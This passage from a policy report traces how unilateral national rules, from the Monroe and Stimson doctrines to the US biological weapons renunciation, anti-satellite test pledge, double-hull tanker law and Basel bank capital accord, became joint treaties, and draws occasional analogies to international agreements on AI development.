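On paper, the United States gave up a good deal of control. Its presidents had previously decided alone what endangered the hemisphere, but now it had one vote and no veto. Two-thirds of the parties could oblige it, against its wishes, to stop trading with a country. "Any State" in Article 3 included the United States, which would have no vote on the response if it attacked a neighbour.

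The Rio Treaty gave Latin American states a promise of help, an equal vote and a legal text they could cite against Washington. According to the Stimson Center's *The Quiet Demise of the Rio Treaty* (2025), they also hoped for economic aid like that going to Europe. American officials wanted Latin American support for the United Nations, and some wanted a stronger front against communism. Both sides therefore had reasons to sign that had little to do with the Monroe Doctrine.

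Lourenço Neto (2015), in *A Conferência do Rio de Janeiro e o Tratado Interamericano*, used Brazilian archives to compare the treaty's final text with what governments had asked for beforehand. In a poll before the conference, Argentina wanted decisions to require unanimity, Uruguay wanted a simple majority, and all the others wanted two-thirds. Thirteen governments wanted collective measures to bind every party, while five, including the United States and Brazil, wanted them to bind only the states that voted for them. The majority's position prevailed, which Lourenço Neto calls an obvious defeat for the United States.

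The joint rule was thus stricter on this point than its most powerful signatory had wanted, which seems to conflict with Underdal's law of the least ambitious program. The exception for armed force probably explains much of the discrepancy, because governments could more easily accept binding votes on embassies and trade when each kept a veto over sending its own soldiers. On the use of force, the most demanding obligation, the text required only what the most reluctant party would accept.

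### What the United States did afterwards

The treaty was first seriously tested in Guatemala. In 1954, at American urging, an inter-American conference in Caracas declared that communist control of an American state would threaten the whole region and would call for consultation. That June, before any consultation took place, the US Central Intelligence Agency organised the overthrow of Guatemala's elected president, Jacobo Arbenz. When Guatemala complained to the UN Security Council, the United States kept the Council from hearing the complaint by arguing that Guatemala first had to go through the Organization of American States (OAS), the regional body set up in 1948. The regional system had failed to restrain the United States, which then used it to avoid scrutiny at the UN.

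In April 1961, the United States backed an invasion of Cuba by exiles at the Bay of Pigs, again without OAS support. President Kennedy said afterwards that his country would act alone if its neighbours failed to meet their commitments against communism.

In the missile crisis of October 1962, by contrast, the Kennedy administration sought and obtained OAS approval before using its navy to stop Soviet weapons from reaching Cuba. No armed attack had yet occurred, so Article 3 did not apply, and a collective decision gave the blockade a legitimacy it would otherwise have lacked. Both sides of the original bargain benefited from the treaty, as the United States gained support against an outside power and the other members had a formal part in the decision.

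In April 1965, President Johnson landed marines in the Dominican Republic during a civil war, partly to prevent what he saw as a second Cuba. More than 20,000 American troops eventually took part. About a week after the first landings, the American ambassador pushed a motion through the Organization of American States (OAS) to create an Inter-American Peace Force, made up almost entirely of the troops already there. Wells writes that the motion officially legitimised the intervention and showed many Latin Americans how completely the United States dominated the OAS.

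Other members ignored the treaty's obligations too. Mexico refused to cut ties with Cuba as OAS resolutions required, and several other governments kept or restored relations despite the sanctions. In 1975 the OAS let each member decide whether to have relations with Cuba.

The worst break came in 1982, when Argentina seized the Falkland Islands, which it calls the Malvinas, and tried to invoke the treaty after Britain sent a fleet to retake them. Seventeen American states backed a resolution that called for a truce and recognised Argentina's claim. The United States abstained and later helped Britain. An American official said that the unlawful force had not come from outside the hemisphere, so the common commitment did not apply. Whatever the merits of Argentina's case, this reading was closer to Monroe's message than to Article 3, which covers an attack by any state.

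Since then, governments have invoked the treaty only twice, after the terrorist attacks of September 2001 and during the Venezuelan crisis of 2019. Article 25 lets a party leave on two years' notice. Mexico left in 2004, followed by Bolivia, Ecuador, Nicaragua and Venezuela. The Stimson Center describes leaving as an easy and highly symbolic way to oppose American dominance.

The unilateral doctrine outlasted the partnership. In its December 2025 National Security Strategy, the White House promised to reassert and enforce the Monroe Doctrine. It added a "Trump Corollary", under which the United States would stop competitors from outside the hemisphere from placing forces or controlling strategically vital assets there. The United States could do this without leaving the Rio Treaty, whose 26 articles neither repeal nor mention the Monroe Doctrine.

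### Shared or disguised?

Historians disagree about whether the United States ever shared its rule. Luster writes in the encyclopedia entry *Rio Conference (1947)* that the treaty effectively altered the unilateral doctrine and created a multilateral commitment. Gene Sessions, whom the Stimson Center quotes, had already called the idea of the United States giving up the doctrine "an illusion" in 1973. In his view, the United States could still act against any revolution that it judged to have foreign support. Carto takes a middle position, arguing that the doctrine's principles entered regional law but Washington could still invoke them alone.

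Lourenço Neto objects to interpreting the treaty in light of the Cold War. The United States lost some points in the negotiations, and its later use of the treaty doesn't prove that the text fully suited it in 1947. He is persuasive about the bargain and Sessions about the power the United States kept after it, but these are partly different questions.

The remaining dispute is whether the treaty changed American conduct. Washington worked hard to get approval in 1962 and 1965, which suggests that it valued approval, and a government that needs approval has some reason to moderate its plans. But the lack of prior approval did not stop it from intervening in Guatemala and the Dominican Republic. Nobody can count the interventions it might have carried out without the treaty.

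### The Drago Doctrine and the 1907 convention

In December 1902, Britain, Germany and Italy blockaded Venezuela's ports over unpaid debts and other claims. Luis María Drago, Argentina's foreign minister, sent a note to Washington arguing that a state's public debt could never justify armed intervention or the occupation of American territory by a European power. Drago wanted to rule out armed debt collection altogether, whereas Roosevelt, in his Corollary two years later, wanted to keep European debt collectors out by having the United States police the debtors.

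The Hague Peace Conference of 1907 adopted a version of Drago's rule in a joint convention, but it worked from an American draft. The convention aimed to avoid "armed conflicts of a pecuniary origin arising from contract debts", according to the official text published by the U.S. State Department. In Article 1, the parties agree not to use armed force to recover contract debts that one government claims from another on behalf of its citizens. This commitment does not apply if the debtor refuses or ignores an offer of arbitration, blocks agreement on its terms, or fails to comply with the award.

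Drago's supporters saw this as a serious dilution. He had ruled out force against states that couldn't pay their public debts, but the convention could be read as permitting it once a debtor had lost an arbitration. Argentina signed with a reservation that public loans could never justify military aggression. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Verdrag nopens de beperking van het gebruik van wapengeweld* (1907) records that the Dominican delegation voted for the American proposal but objected to part of the arbitration condition, warning that its interpretation could lead to "extreme consequences". Argentina, which had proposed the rule, never joined the resulting treaty. The list of parties in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Convention respecting the limitation of the employment of force* (1907) shows no ratification by Argentina, Bolivia, Chile or Colombia.

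The argument for the compromise is that it bound creditors. Britain and Germany, two of the three blockading powers, ratified the convention. They would have been unlikely to do so if debtors could refuse both payment and arbitration without consequence. A government that wanted to send warships now had to offer arbitration first. But the rule covered only the recovery of contract debts, and the United States later took control of customs revenue in Nicaragua and Haiti on grounds of order and security.

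### The Stimson Doctrine

Japanese troops began occupying Manchuria, in north-eastern China, in September 1931. On 7 January 1932, the American secretary of state, Henry Stimson, told Japan and China in identical notes that the United States would not recognise any arrangement that impaired its treaty rights in China or resulted from a breach of the 1928 Pact of Paris, in which most of the world's states had renounced war. Formally, Stimson had limited only his own government's conduct, but he wanted to deny Japan the legal benefits of conquest. The promise required very little of the United States.

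Other states took up the American non-recognition rule within weeks. In March 1932, the Assembly of the League of Nations declared that League members must not recognise any situation, treaty or agreement brought about in breach of the League Covenant or the Pact of Paris. The American rule had partly protected US interests in China, but the Assembly's version left out American treaty rights and so was more general.

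Argentina's foreign minister, Carlos Saavedra Lamas, then wrote the principle into the Anti-War Treaty that six Latin American states signed in Rio de Janeiro in October 1933. Article 2 bars the parties from recognising territorial arrangements obtained by force. If a party breaks the rules, Article 3 commits the others to adopt a common position and apply political, legal or economic pressure, but forbids diplomatic or armed intervention. The United States joined the following year. Argentina had taken an American rule and added the limit on intervention that Latin American governments had long wanted from Washington.

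Neither text made Japan leave Manchuria. Japan set up a puppet state there, announced its withdrawal from the League in 1933 and held the territory until 1945. Other governments abandoned the principle when it became inconvenient. El Salvador recognised the puppet state in 1934, and Britain recognised Italy's conquest of Ethiopia in 1938. Recognition is a public act, so everyone could see these breaches, but no penalty followed.

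The principle outlasted the League. The OAS Charter of 1948 and a UN General Assembly declaration of 1970 both contain versions of it, and the United States refused for half a century to recognise the Soviet annexation of the Baltic states.

### How the joint rules compare with the originals

The scores below compare each joint text with the unilateral rule that came before it, using the five measures of force.

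| Measure | Rio Treaty | 1907 convention | League resolution and Anti-War Treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stringency | Higher: parties owe help and must apply sanctions, but need not fight | Lower: force is possible if the debtor refuses arbitration or ignores the award | Similar: no recognition of gains made by force |
| Bindingness | Higher: a policy became a treaty duty | Higher: a diplomatic note became a treaty duty | Higher: a diplomatic note became a resolution, then a treaty duty |
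| Coverage | Wider: 19 signatories, but no European power | Wider: includes major creditors, but not Argentina | Wider: League members and several American states, but Japan defied it |
| Checking | Better on paper: ministers can vote on a response, but did not restrain the United States | Better: arbitrators can rule on the claim | Little change: breaches are visible but go unpunished |
| Durability | Mixed: two years' notice to leave, and five states have left | Higher: one year's notice to leave | Mixed: governments broke the rule in the 1930s, but later texts revived it |

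Each rule became more binding and covered more states when it was put into a treaty, as one would expect. Whether the states it was meant to restrain signed the treaty is more revealing. Monroe's warning was addressed to European powers, which the Rio Treaty left out. Stimson's notes were a response to Japan, which ignored the principle. Only the 1907 convention was signed by the states the rule was originally meant to restrain, and it is also the only one of the three whose central prohibition became plainly weaker.

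Three cases can't establish a rule, but the trade-off makes sense. States protected by a rule can agree to strict wording because they give up little, while states restrained by it will ask for exceptions. The Rio Treaty did place a new restraint on one signatory, the United States, and that part of the treaty worked least well. A government that wants a rival to limit its AI development is closer to Drago's position than to Monroe's, because a strict text signed only by its friends would leave out the country it is worried about.

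## Historical cases: states that restrained their own weapons

A government that gives up a weapon first can then ask its rivals to accept the same limit. This avoids the double standard that Latin American governments complained about in the Monroe Doctrine, under which the United States kept a freedom to intervene that it denied to others. But if the governments are in a prisoner's dilemma, a rival still has no reason to follow, because it is better off keeping the weapon whatever the first government does.

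Five well-known attempts to share such a rule ended very differently.

| Original rule | Joint text | Time between them | Legal position |
|---|---|---|---|
| US renunciation of biological weapons, November 1969 | Biological Weapons Convention, April 1972 | Under 2½ years | In force since 1975 |
| China's pledge not to use nuclear weapons first, October 1964 | Mutual pledge with Russia, September 1994 | Almost 30 years | Part of a Chinese-Russian treaty since 2001, but no wider treaty |
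| US pledge to stop destructive anti-satellite missile tests, April 2022 | UN General Assembly resolution, December 2022 | Under 8 months | Not binding |
| US withdrawal of short-range nuclear weapons, September 1991 | None | The Soviet Union responded in 8 days | Parallel announcements |
| Soviet and American halts to nuclear testing, 1991 and 1992 | Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, September 1996 | 4 to 5 years | Not in force |

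### Biological weapons

On 25 November 1969, President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, including those designed only to incapacitate, and limit its research to defences such as vaccines. In *Remarks Announcing Decisions on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (1969), he warned that germ warfare could cause global epidemics. He also endorsed a British draft convention of 26 August 1969, which until then only Canada had supported. Other states therefore had a joint text to consider the day they heard about the American rule. The U.S. State Department describes the announcement as a unilateral decision intended to lead to a convention.

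Nixon extended the ban to toxins in February 1970, and the United States destroyed its whole stockpile over the next three years, according to *Biological warfare* in Issues in Science and Technology. The Soviet Union at first opposed a treaty that covered biological weapons separately from chemical ones. It changed its position in 1971 and then settled the final wording with the United States, according to Leitenberg's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*. The resulting convention dates from 10 April 1972 and took effect on 26 March 1975, according to *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol*.

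The convention, the first treaty to outlaw an entire category of weapon, is in some ways stricter than Nixon's rule. Its parties promise never to develop, produce or keep biological weapons, or help anyone else acquire them. The BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025) lists 189 parties, including all five permanent members of the UN Security Council.

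The negotiators of the Biological Weapons Convention gave up most of the provisions for checking compliance. Under the British draft, the UN Secretary-General would have investigated complaints that a state had used biological weapons. Under the final text, a party that suspects a breach can complain to the Security Council, where each permanent member has a veto. The convention has no inspectors and no organisation to run it, only a support unit that the parties agreed in 2022 to enlarge from three employees to four. Parties are supposed to report every year on their laboratories and on disease outbreaks, but as of September 2025 they had never submitted more than 113 reports in one year.

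Each party to the Biological Weapons Convention decides for itself what counts as defence. The convention allows parties to hold agents for protective purposes. Similarly, the secret order behind Nixon's speech renouncing biological weapons (Office of the Historian, *National Security Decision Memorandum 35*, 1969) allowed research into offensive aspects of biological agents where defence required it. Outsiders can struggle to tell such work from weapons development. They would have the same trouble with a company that trained a dangerous AI model and said it was studying safeguards.

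The Soviet government took advantage of the lack of inspections. According to Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, it decided between 1969 and 1971 to build a new offensive programme, which started in about 1972. Its scientists used genetic engineering to make bacteria and viruses better suited to war than natural strains. *Bioweapons from Russia* in Issues in Science and Technology counts five military facilities and nearly 50 other institutes and factories that worked under civilian cover. In 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The programme's full scale became known only when senior scientists defected in 1989 and 1992. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the breach in 1992, but later Russian officials have denied it.

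The American example does not seem to have led Moscow to restrain its own programme. A scientist from the Soviet programme later claimed that its work in the 1960s was so unproductive that the military considered ending it. The government expanded it instead. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, US officials ran a disinformation campaign in the late 1960s which falsely implied that the United States had a secret biological weapons programme. This may have encouraged the expansion by reinforcing a Soviet belief that the American programme never ended. The evidence on motives is thin, because the Soviet documents remain classified and the scientists who talked did not take part in the highest-level decisions.

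Davis (1999), in *Nuclear blindness*, adds that after 1972 Western governments closed intelligence desks, cut budgets and let their specialists retire or move on. If he is right, the renunciation and the treaty together reduced informal checking.

Attempts to add formal verification to the Biological Weapons Convention have not succeeded. The parties spent more than six years on a protocol with site visits, but the United States rejected it in 2001, arguing that the visits would expose defence and commercial secrets without catching cheats. By then the United States, the first mover, had become one of the obstacles to a stronger joint rule. A newer working group ended its December 2025 session without a final report, according to CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections, and on to the Meeting of States* (2025). After another session in August 2026, it had five negotiating days left,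 according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026). The group decides by consensus, so a single government can block an agreement.

### No first use of nuclear weapons

China exploded its first nuclear device on 16 October 1964 and promised the same day never to be the first to use nuclear weapons. In January 1994, it sent a draft treaty on mutual no first use to the United States, Russia, Britain and France, the other nuclear powers that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises. The four did not negotiate on it. That September, however, China and Russia promised not to use nuclear weapons first against each other, and repeated the promise in Article 2 of their 2001 friendship treaty.

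One no-first-use pledge did become a legal duty, but only between China and Russia, whose relations were already improving. Shortly before, in November 1993, Russia had dropped the Soviet Union's 1982 promise to the whole world not to use nuclear weapons first. In 2024, China again proposed a no-first-use treaty or joint statement among the five recognized nuclear powers. That October, the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, also urged nuclear-weapon states to agree on no first use, according to the United Nations' *Nuclear Posturing Part of Discourse amid Emergence of New Theatres of War*.

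India adopted a no-first-use policy after its 1998 nuclear tests. In 2003 it added an exception that allows it to answer a major biological or chemical attack with nuclear weapons. On 19 October 2026, the Indian member of parliament Manish Tewari told the General Assembly's disarmament committee that India was ready to give legal form to both its no-first-use policy and its promise not to use nuclear weapons against states that have none (News India Times, 2026). "We are prepared to convert these undertakings into multilateral legal arrangements," he said, as quoted in The Tribune's *Universal, non-discriminatory and verifiable*.

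India had made this offer before. IANS's *India offers to put no-first-use of nuclear weapons commitment into multilateral legal agreement* describes Tewari as reiterating it, and he cited Indian papers from 2006 and 2007. The same report notes that India and China are the only nuclear-armed states to have disavowed first use.

Other states have not accepted a no-first-use rule mainly because some of them rely on the threat of using nuclear weapons first. The United States has promised to protect allies in Europe and Asia, with nuclear weapons if necessary, even if the attacker uses none. In its 2022 review of nuclear policy, it rejected no first use because of the non-nuclear weapons its competitors were building. Pakistan fears India's larger conventional army, and Russia has similar worries about NATO. China and India expect to need nuclear weapons mainly for retaliation, so they give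 up less by following the rule than the states they want to sign it would.

A promise not to use nuclear weapons first is also hard to verify, because it leaves the missiles in place and the first clear proof of a breach would be a nuclear explosion. Detection would come too late for the kind of threshold used in the formal models to help. The Soviet pledge of 1982 gives sceptics some support, since documents found in East German archives after 1990 described exercises in which Soviet-led forces made early nuclear strikes. Britain complained in 2024 about China's lack of transparency over its arsenal, according to the United Nations' *Delegate Tells First Committee*. Supporters reply that a state can make its pledge more believable by storing warheads apart from missiles. This is reasonable, but a treaty on storage would be a different and more demanding rule that required intrusive inspections.

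States also disagree about who should sign. China addresses its proposal to the five recognised nuclear powers, which leaves out India. A treaty that included India would treat it as a nuclear-weapon state, a status China does not accept. China and India have nearly the same unilateral rule but have still not written it into an agreement with each other.

### Destructive anti-satellite tests

In November 2021, Russia destroyed one of its own satellites with a missile and scattered more than 1,500 trackable fragments in orbit. On 18 April 2022, Vice President Kamala Harris announced that the United States would no longer conduct destructive tests of direct-ascent anti-satellite missiles, which fly from the Earth's surface or an aircraft straight to their target. She called on other governments to make the same pledge.

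The UN General Assembly backed the American rule on 7 December 2022 by 155 votes to 9, with 9 abstentions and 20 members not voting (*Destructive direct-ascent anti-satellite missile testing*, 2022). Russia, China, Belarus, Bolivia, the Central African Republic, Cuba, Iran, Nicaragua and Syria voted against. India and Pakistan were among those that abstained. The Central African Republic had supported the text in committee a month earlier, and SpaceNews reported that its reasons for switching were unknown.

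The UN adopted the American rule without weakening it. The resolution calls on all states not to conduct destructive anti-satellite (ASAT) tests and to keep working towards legally binding instruments, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *U.N. Approves Resolution Not to Conduct Destructive ASAT Tests*. But the resolution itself is not legally binding, as Foye and Rosa Hernández (2022) point out in *UN First Committee Calls for ASAT Test Ban*.

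Voting for the resolution also committed a government to less than making its own pledge did. When 155 states voted yes, only nine had joined the United States in making the pledge, according to Breaking Defense's *US call for halting kinetic anti-satellite tests gets boost from UN vote* (2022). By October 2023 the total had reached 37 (Secure World Foundation, *Direct-Ascent Antisatellite Missile Tests*). The pledge matters most for the states that have demonstrated the weapon, which the foundation lists as the United States, Russia, China and India. Of those four, only the United States had made the pledge. Two of the others opposed the resolution and one abstained.

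Russia and China objected that the rule limits one kind of test but not the weapons themselves. They prefer a treaty against weapons in space, which they first proposed in 2008. The United States replied that their draft lacked verification and would not stop anyone from building ground-based anti-satellite missiles. Both objections have some merit. The United States had destroyed satellites in tests or operations in 1985 and 2008, so it could stop testing and still have a working capability. It also depends on satellites more than any other country, so it had much to gain from less debris in orbit.

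A pledge not to conduct destructive anti-satellite tests is much easier to verify than a pledge of no first use. Such a test leaves debris that radars in several countries can track, so a breach would be public within hours or days. But the General Assembly could not give Russia or China a reason to sign.

### The nuclear initiatives of 1991

On 27 September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy its nuclear artillery shells and the warheads of its short-range ground-launched missiles. It would also remove tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for use in battle, from its surface ships and attack submarines. Bush invited the Soviet Union to do the same but did not wait for an answer. Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar steps on 5 October and added a one-year halt to nuclear tests. Bush and Boris Yeltsin announced further cuts in January 1992.

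The two governments withdrew thousands of warheads this way. The START treaty on long-range weapons, which the two presidents had signed that July, had taken about nine years to negotiate. The initiatives look like Osgood's strategy of announced concessions, except that Bush started with a very large step. He was in a hurry because the Soviet Union was breaking up after a failed coup in August, and nobody could be sure who would control the warheads spread across its republics.

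Both sides also had less use for the weapons than before. The Warsaw Pact had dissolved, and American nuclear shells fired from western Germany would have landed elsewhere in the reunified country or on its newly democratic neighbours. NATO still valued the air-dropped bombs in Europe, and Bush kept them there.

The two presidents never turned their announcements into a treaty. They set no common definitions and arranged no inspections, so neither side could count what the other had destroyed. American officials have since accused Russia of keeping some ground-launched warheads that it promised to eliminate, while Russian officials have described the initiatives as goodwill gestures that created no obligations. Outsiders can't settle the dispute without an agreed text or inspection reports.

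The United States has also begun to reverse one of its steps. In 2023, Congress ordered the development of a new nuclear-armed cruise missile for submarines, a type of weapon that Bush had withdrawn from sea and stored on land. Congress could do this without amending or leaving a treaty. Negotiating a formal agreement in 1991 might have prevented these problems, but the agreement might also have come too late, since the Soviet Union dissolved that December.

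### Test moratoria and the test ban

Governments had tried to match each other's restraint on nuclear tests long before 1991. The Soviet Union announced a halt in March 1958, and the United States and Britain followed that autumn. All three stopped testing after a few final Soviet explosions. The informal moratorium lasted until 30 August 1961, when the Soviet government announced that it would resume testing. It exploded a bomb two days later, and the United States resumed testing within weeks.

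A second attempt produced a treaty in eight weeks. On 10 June 1963, President John F. Kennedy promised not to test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. On 5 August, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which prohibits tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The negotiators left out underground tests because they could not agree on inspections, and both superpowers went on to conduct hundreds of them. France and China did not join.

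Other states did not always reciprocate such steps. In August 1985, Gorbachev stopped all Soviet nuclear tests and invited the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration declined, partly because it wanted to test new weapons and doubted that it could detect small Soviet explosions. The United States kept testing, and the Soviet Union resumed its own tests after about 18 months.

The next round of pauses began when Gorbachev halted Soviet nuclear tests in October 1991. France paused in April 1992, and the US Congress imposed a nine-month moratorium that autumn, which President Bill Clinton later extended. These pauses helped start negotiations on a complete ban in 1994, but France resumed testing in 1995 and China continued until July 1996, each finishing a series before the treaty opened for signature.

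India blocked the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty at the disarmament conference in Geneva because the text set no timetable for nuclear disarmament and made Indian ratification a condition for entry into force. Australia then took the treaty to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it on 10 September 1996 by 158 votes to 3 (India, Bhutan and Libya), with 5 abstentions. The treaty opened for signature two weeks later.

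On paper, the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is stronger than the national moratoria on testing. It prohibits all nuclear explosions, provides for on-site inspections and sets up a worldwide network of monitoring stations. But it cannot enter into force until 44 named states have ratified it, and nine of those ratifications are missing. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed without ratifying, and India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. Russia ratified in 2000 but revoked its ratification in November 2023, saying it wanted to match the American position.

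Barrett recommended a participation threshold to protect early signatories, but the threshold in the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty gave each of 44 governments a veto over its entry into force. The treaty's designers wanted to make sure it covered every state with nuclear potential, and as a result it does not legally bind any of them in full.

The US Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty on 13 October 1999 by 51 votes to 48. Opponents doubted that the government could keep its warheads reliable forever without tests, or detect very small explosions in other countries. Yet the United States has carried out no nuclear explosion since September 1992. Its government was willing to follow the rule but wanted to remain free to drop it. President Donald Trump raised that possibility in October 2025 when he said he had ordered nuclear tests to begin, although his energy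 secretary then said that these would involve no nuclear explosions.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has not entered into force, but its monitoring network already operates and detected all six North Korean nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017. On-site inspections cannot begin until the treaty takes effect, so outside inspectors cannot yet settle disputes such as the one over the American claim in 2019 that Russia had probably conducted very small tests.

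### Which restraints spread, and how long they last

Restraint may spread when the weapon is of little use to its owner. The nuclear artillery of 1991 fits this explanation well. The biological weapons of 1969 fit only if a weapon that works can still be of little use. *Biological warfare* says that Nixon ended the American programme just as it reached fruition, and Davis insists that it had produced usable weapons. The United States could do without them because it had nuclear weapons to deter attacks, and it had good reason to discourage cheap alternatives that smaller states could copy.

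The Soviet Union also had nuclear weapons, but it chose to build more biological ones, which suggests that a weapon's usefulness depends as much on a government's judgement as on the weapon itself. China and India gain little from keeping the option of a nuclear first strike, but their no-first-use rule hasn't spread because other nuclear states would give up more by adopting it. A first mover's willingness to give something up is therefore weak evidence that its rivals will. Similarly, an AI developer that holds back a model with few customers would learn little about whether a competitor would hold back a profitable one.

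The Partial Test Ban Treaty is a different kind of exception. Both superpowers valued nuclear testing, but they could give up a large part of it because they could test underground instead. The treaty reduced radioactive fallout without stopping either weapons programme. A good substitute can make a rule acceptable even when states highly value the activity it restricts.

The cases also support the view that matched steps are fast and fragile, though there are exceptions. The United States did not match Gorbachev's 1985 halt to nuclear testing, although doing so would have been simple. The American test moratorium has lasted for more than 30 years and through six presidents, although it would have been easy to abandon. Treaties do not always last. In August 2019 the United States left the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which had included years of inspections, after accusing Russia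 of breaking it.

But Washington had to give six months' notice before leaving the treaty, whereas the Soviet Union gave two days' notice before its first test of 1961. A notice period gives the other parties time to object, make an offer or prepare, and that time may be worth more when a rival could quickly gain a decisive lead. It doesn't help when a state breaks a treaty without withdrawing, as the Soviet Union did with the Biological Weapons Convention.

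## Historical cases: national safety and pollution rules

A government that gives up a weapon has little leverage over a rival that keeps it, but one that regulates oil tankers, banks or chemicals usually has more, because foreign companies want to use its ports or sell in its markets. Its own companies may also press for a joint rule, since without one they bear costs that their foreign competitors avoid.

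All four national rules discussed here led to a joint text, so they can't show how often such rules fail to spread. They are more useful for seeing what led other governments to act and what the first country kept for itself.

### Double hulls

In March 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska and spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil. Congress responded with the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. Section 4115, reprinted in the National Research Council's *Double-Hull Tanker Legislation* (1998), requires tankers in American waters to have a double hull. The space between the outer hull and the cargo tanks holds no oil, so none escapes if a collision or grounding pierces only the outer hull.

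The act also applied to foreign ships, which carried a substantial amount of the oil the United States imported. In November 1990, three months after the act became law, the American government proposed a worldwide double-hull rule to the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping. An IMO committee adopted a version in March 1992 by amending MARPOL, the main treaty on pollution from ships. Regulation 13F covered new tankers and Regulation 13G covered existing ones.

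The U.S. Coast Guard's *Double Hull Standards for Vessels Carrying Oil in Bulk* (1995) set dimensions consistent with the IMO's for the space between a tanker's two hulls. The IMO text requires the space along the sides of a large tanker to be half a metre wide plus one metre for every 20,000 tons the ship can carry, up to two metres, so a 20,000-ton tanker needs 1.5 metres.

The main technical difference was the mid-deck tanker, which MARPOL allowed and the American act did not. This design has double sides but no double bottom. A horizontal deck divides the cargo, so the oil in the lower tanks pushes down on the ship's bottom less than the sea pushes up. If the bottom tears, water should push in and hold most of the oil back. An IMO study concluded that the design was as good as a double hull at limiting the total oil lost. The American delegation objected that nobody was building or operating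 such a ship, according to Marine Link's *DOUBLE HULL UPDATE*. The Coast Guard told Congress in December 1992 that it had found no design equal to the double hull for groundings.

The phase-out dates for old ships differed more. The last row of the table shows them for a single-hull tanker of at least 30,000 gross tons, delivered in 1985.

| | Oil Pollution Act, 1990 | MARPOL, 1992 | MARPOL, 2003 |
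|---|---|---|---|
| Design of large new tankers | Double hull only | Double hull, mid-deck or approved equivalent | Same as 1992 |
| Applies to building contracts from | 30 June 1990 | 6 July 1993 | Same as 1992 |
| End of existing single-hull tankers | By age, and all by 2010, except at offshore unloading sites until 2015 | 25 or 30 years after delivery | Between 2005 and 2010, with extensions for some ships to 2015 at the latest |
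| Example ship must stop | 2008 | 2015 | 2010 |

MARPOL gave the example ship seven more years than the American act did, but it was stricter for some smaller and older ships. About 40 American tankers would have needed a double hull sooner under MARPOL's Regulation 13G than under the act.

The IMO's amendment procedure helped the proposal pass. Governments had until 6 January 1993 to object to the 1992 amendments, and silence counted as consent. Blocking them would have taken objections from a third of the parties, or from parties with half of the world's merchant tonnage. Underdal's law of the least ambitious program applies when everyone must agree, but here a reluctant government could opt out on its own and needed many allies to stop the rule for everyone else.

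On 23 December 1992 the United States declared that Regulations 13F and 13G would not enter into force for it without its express approval. According to the Federal Register (2002), it made a similar declaration in February 2002 about a stricter timetable, maintaining that its own act was still more stringent. The American government had persuaded other states to adopt a version of its rule without accepting that version for itself. It did make some allowance for MARPOL in practice. Under a later policy, the U.S. Coast Guard put the MARPOL phase-out date on the certificates of tankers that sailed to or between foreign ports.

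The two timetables also weakened each other. Single-hull ships that the act barred from American waters could keep trading with other countries until MARPOL retired them, according to a National Academies Press volume. MARPOL let large tankers trade until they were 30 years old, so they could keep supplying the United States through the offshore sites that the act exempted. The National Research Council concluded that these two provisions together had "virtually nullified" the American age limit for large single-hull tankers.

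MARPOL became stricter after two more spills. The tanker *Erika* broke up off France in December 1999, and IMO members agreed on a faster phase-out of single-hull tankers in April 2001. After the *Prestige* sank off Spain in November 2002, the European Union put its own stricter timetable into force in October 2003. That December, IMO members moved the main deadline from 2015 to 2010, according to the Oil & Gas Journal's *International Maritime Organization agrees to ban single-hull tankers by 2010* (2003). They also barred single-hull tankers of 5,000 tons or more from carrying heavy oil starting in April 2005, with some exceptions. Governments could let certain old ships continue past the deadline, but under IMO's *Amendments To Regulation 13g, Addition Of New Regulation 13h*, other countries could refuse them entry to their ports.

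For new ships, the 1992 MARPOL rule was nearly as strict as the American one. MARPOL allowed mid-deck tankers, but a shipowner who hoped to serve American ports had little reason to order one. For old ships, the MARPOL rule was weaker at first but came close to the American one after 2003, with far wider coverage.

The early figures don't show whether double hulls reduced oil spills. American waters had no spill of more than a million gallons between 1991 and 1995, but the National Research Council did not credit the act, because most of its requirements had barely begun to take effect. The council thought that port inspections and oil companies' own checks on ships were possibly the major reasons. Its calculations suggested that a full switch to double hulls would prevent four out of five spills from collisions and groundings.

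### Bank capital

Bank capital is roughly the owners' money in a bank, which absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. After several Latin American governments stopped paying their debts in 1982, the US Congress told regulators to strengthen banks' capital. Regulators feared that a stricter American rule would drive business to foreign banks, especially Japanese ones, which held less capital and could therefore lend more cheaply.

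In January 1987, American regulators and the Bank of England agreed on a common rule. They supervised New York and London, the two financial centres that no large international bank could easily avoid, and foreign banks had to expect the rule to apply to them there. Japan soon joined the talks. The Basle Committee, a group of banking supervisors from the G-10 industrial countries, had already worked on the problem for several years, and it published a joint standard in July 1988.

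The Basle Committee's *International Convergence of Capital Measurement and Capital Standards* (1988) committed G-10 central banks to common minimum standards by the end of 1992. Its introduction, which the Basle Committee (2001) kept in a later amended edition, gives two aims. One was to make banks sounder, and the other was to reduce competitive inequality between countries, which had been the first mover's original worry.

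The accord requires a bank to hold capital equal to at least 8% of its assets, with each asset weighted by its risk. Suppose a bank holds $100 million of government bonds with a weight of zero, $100 million of home mortgages with a weight of 50%, and $100 million of company loans with a weight of 100%. Its weighted assets are 0 + 50 + 100 = $150 million, so it needs $12 million of capital. At least half of the required capital must be core capital, mainly shareholders' money and retained profits.

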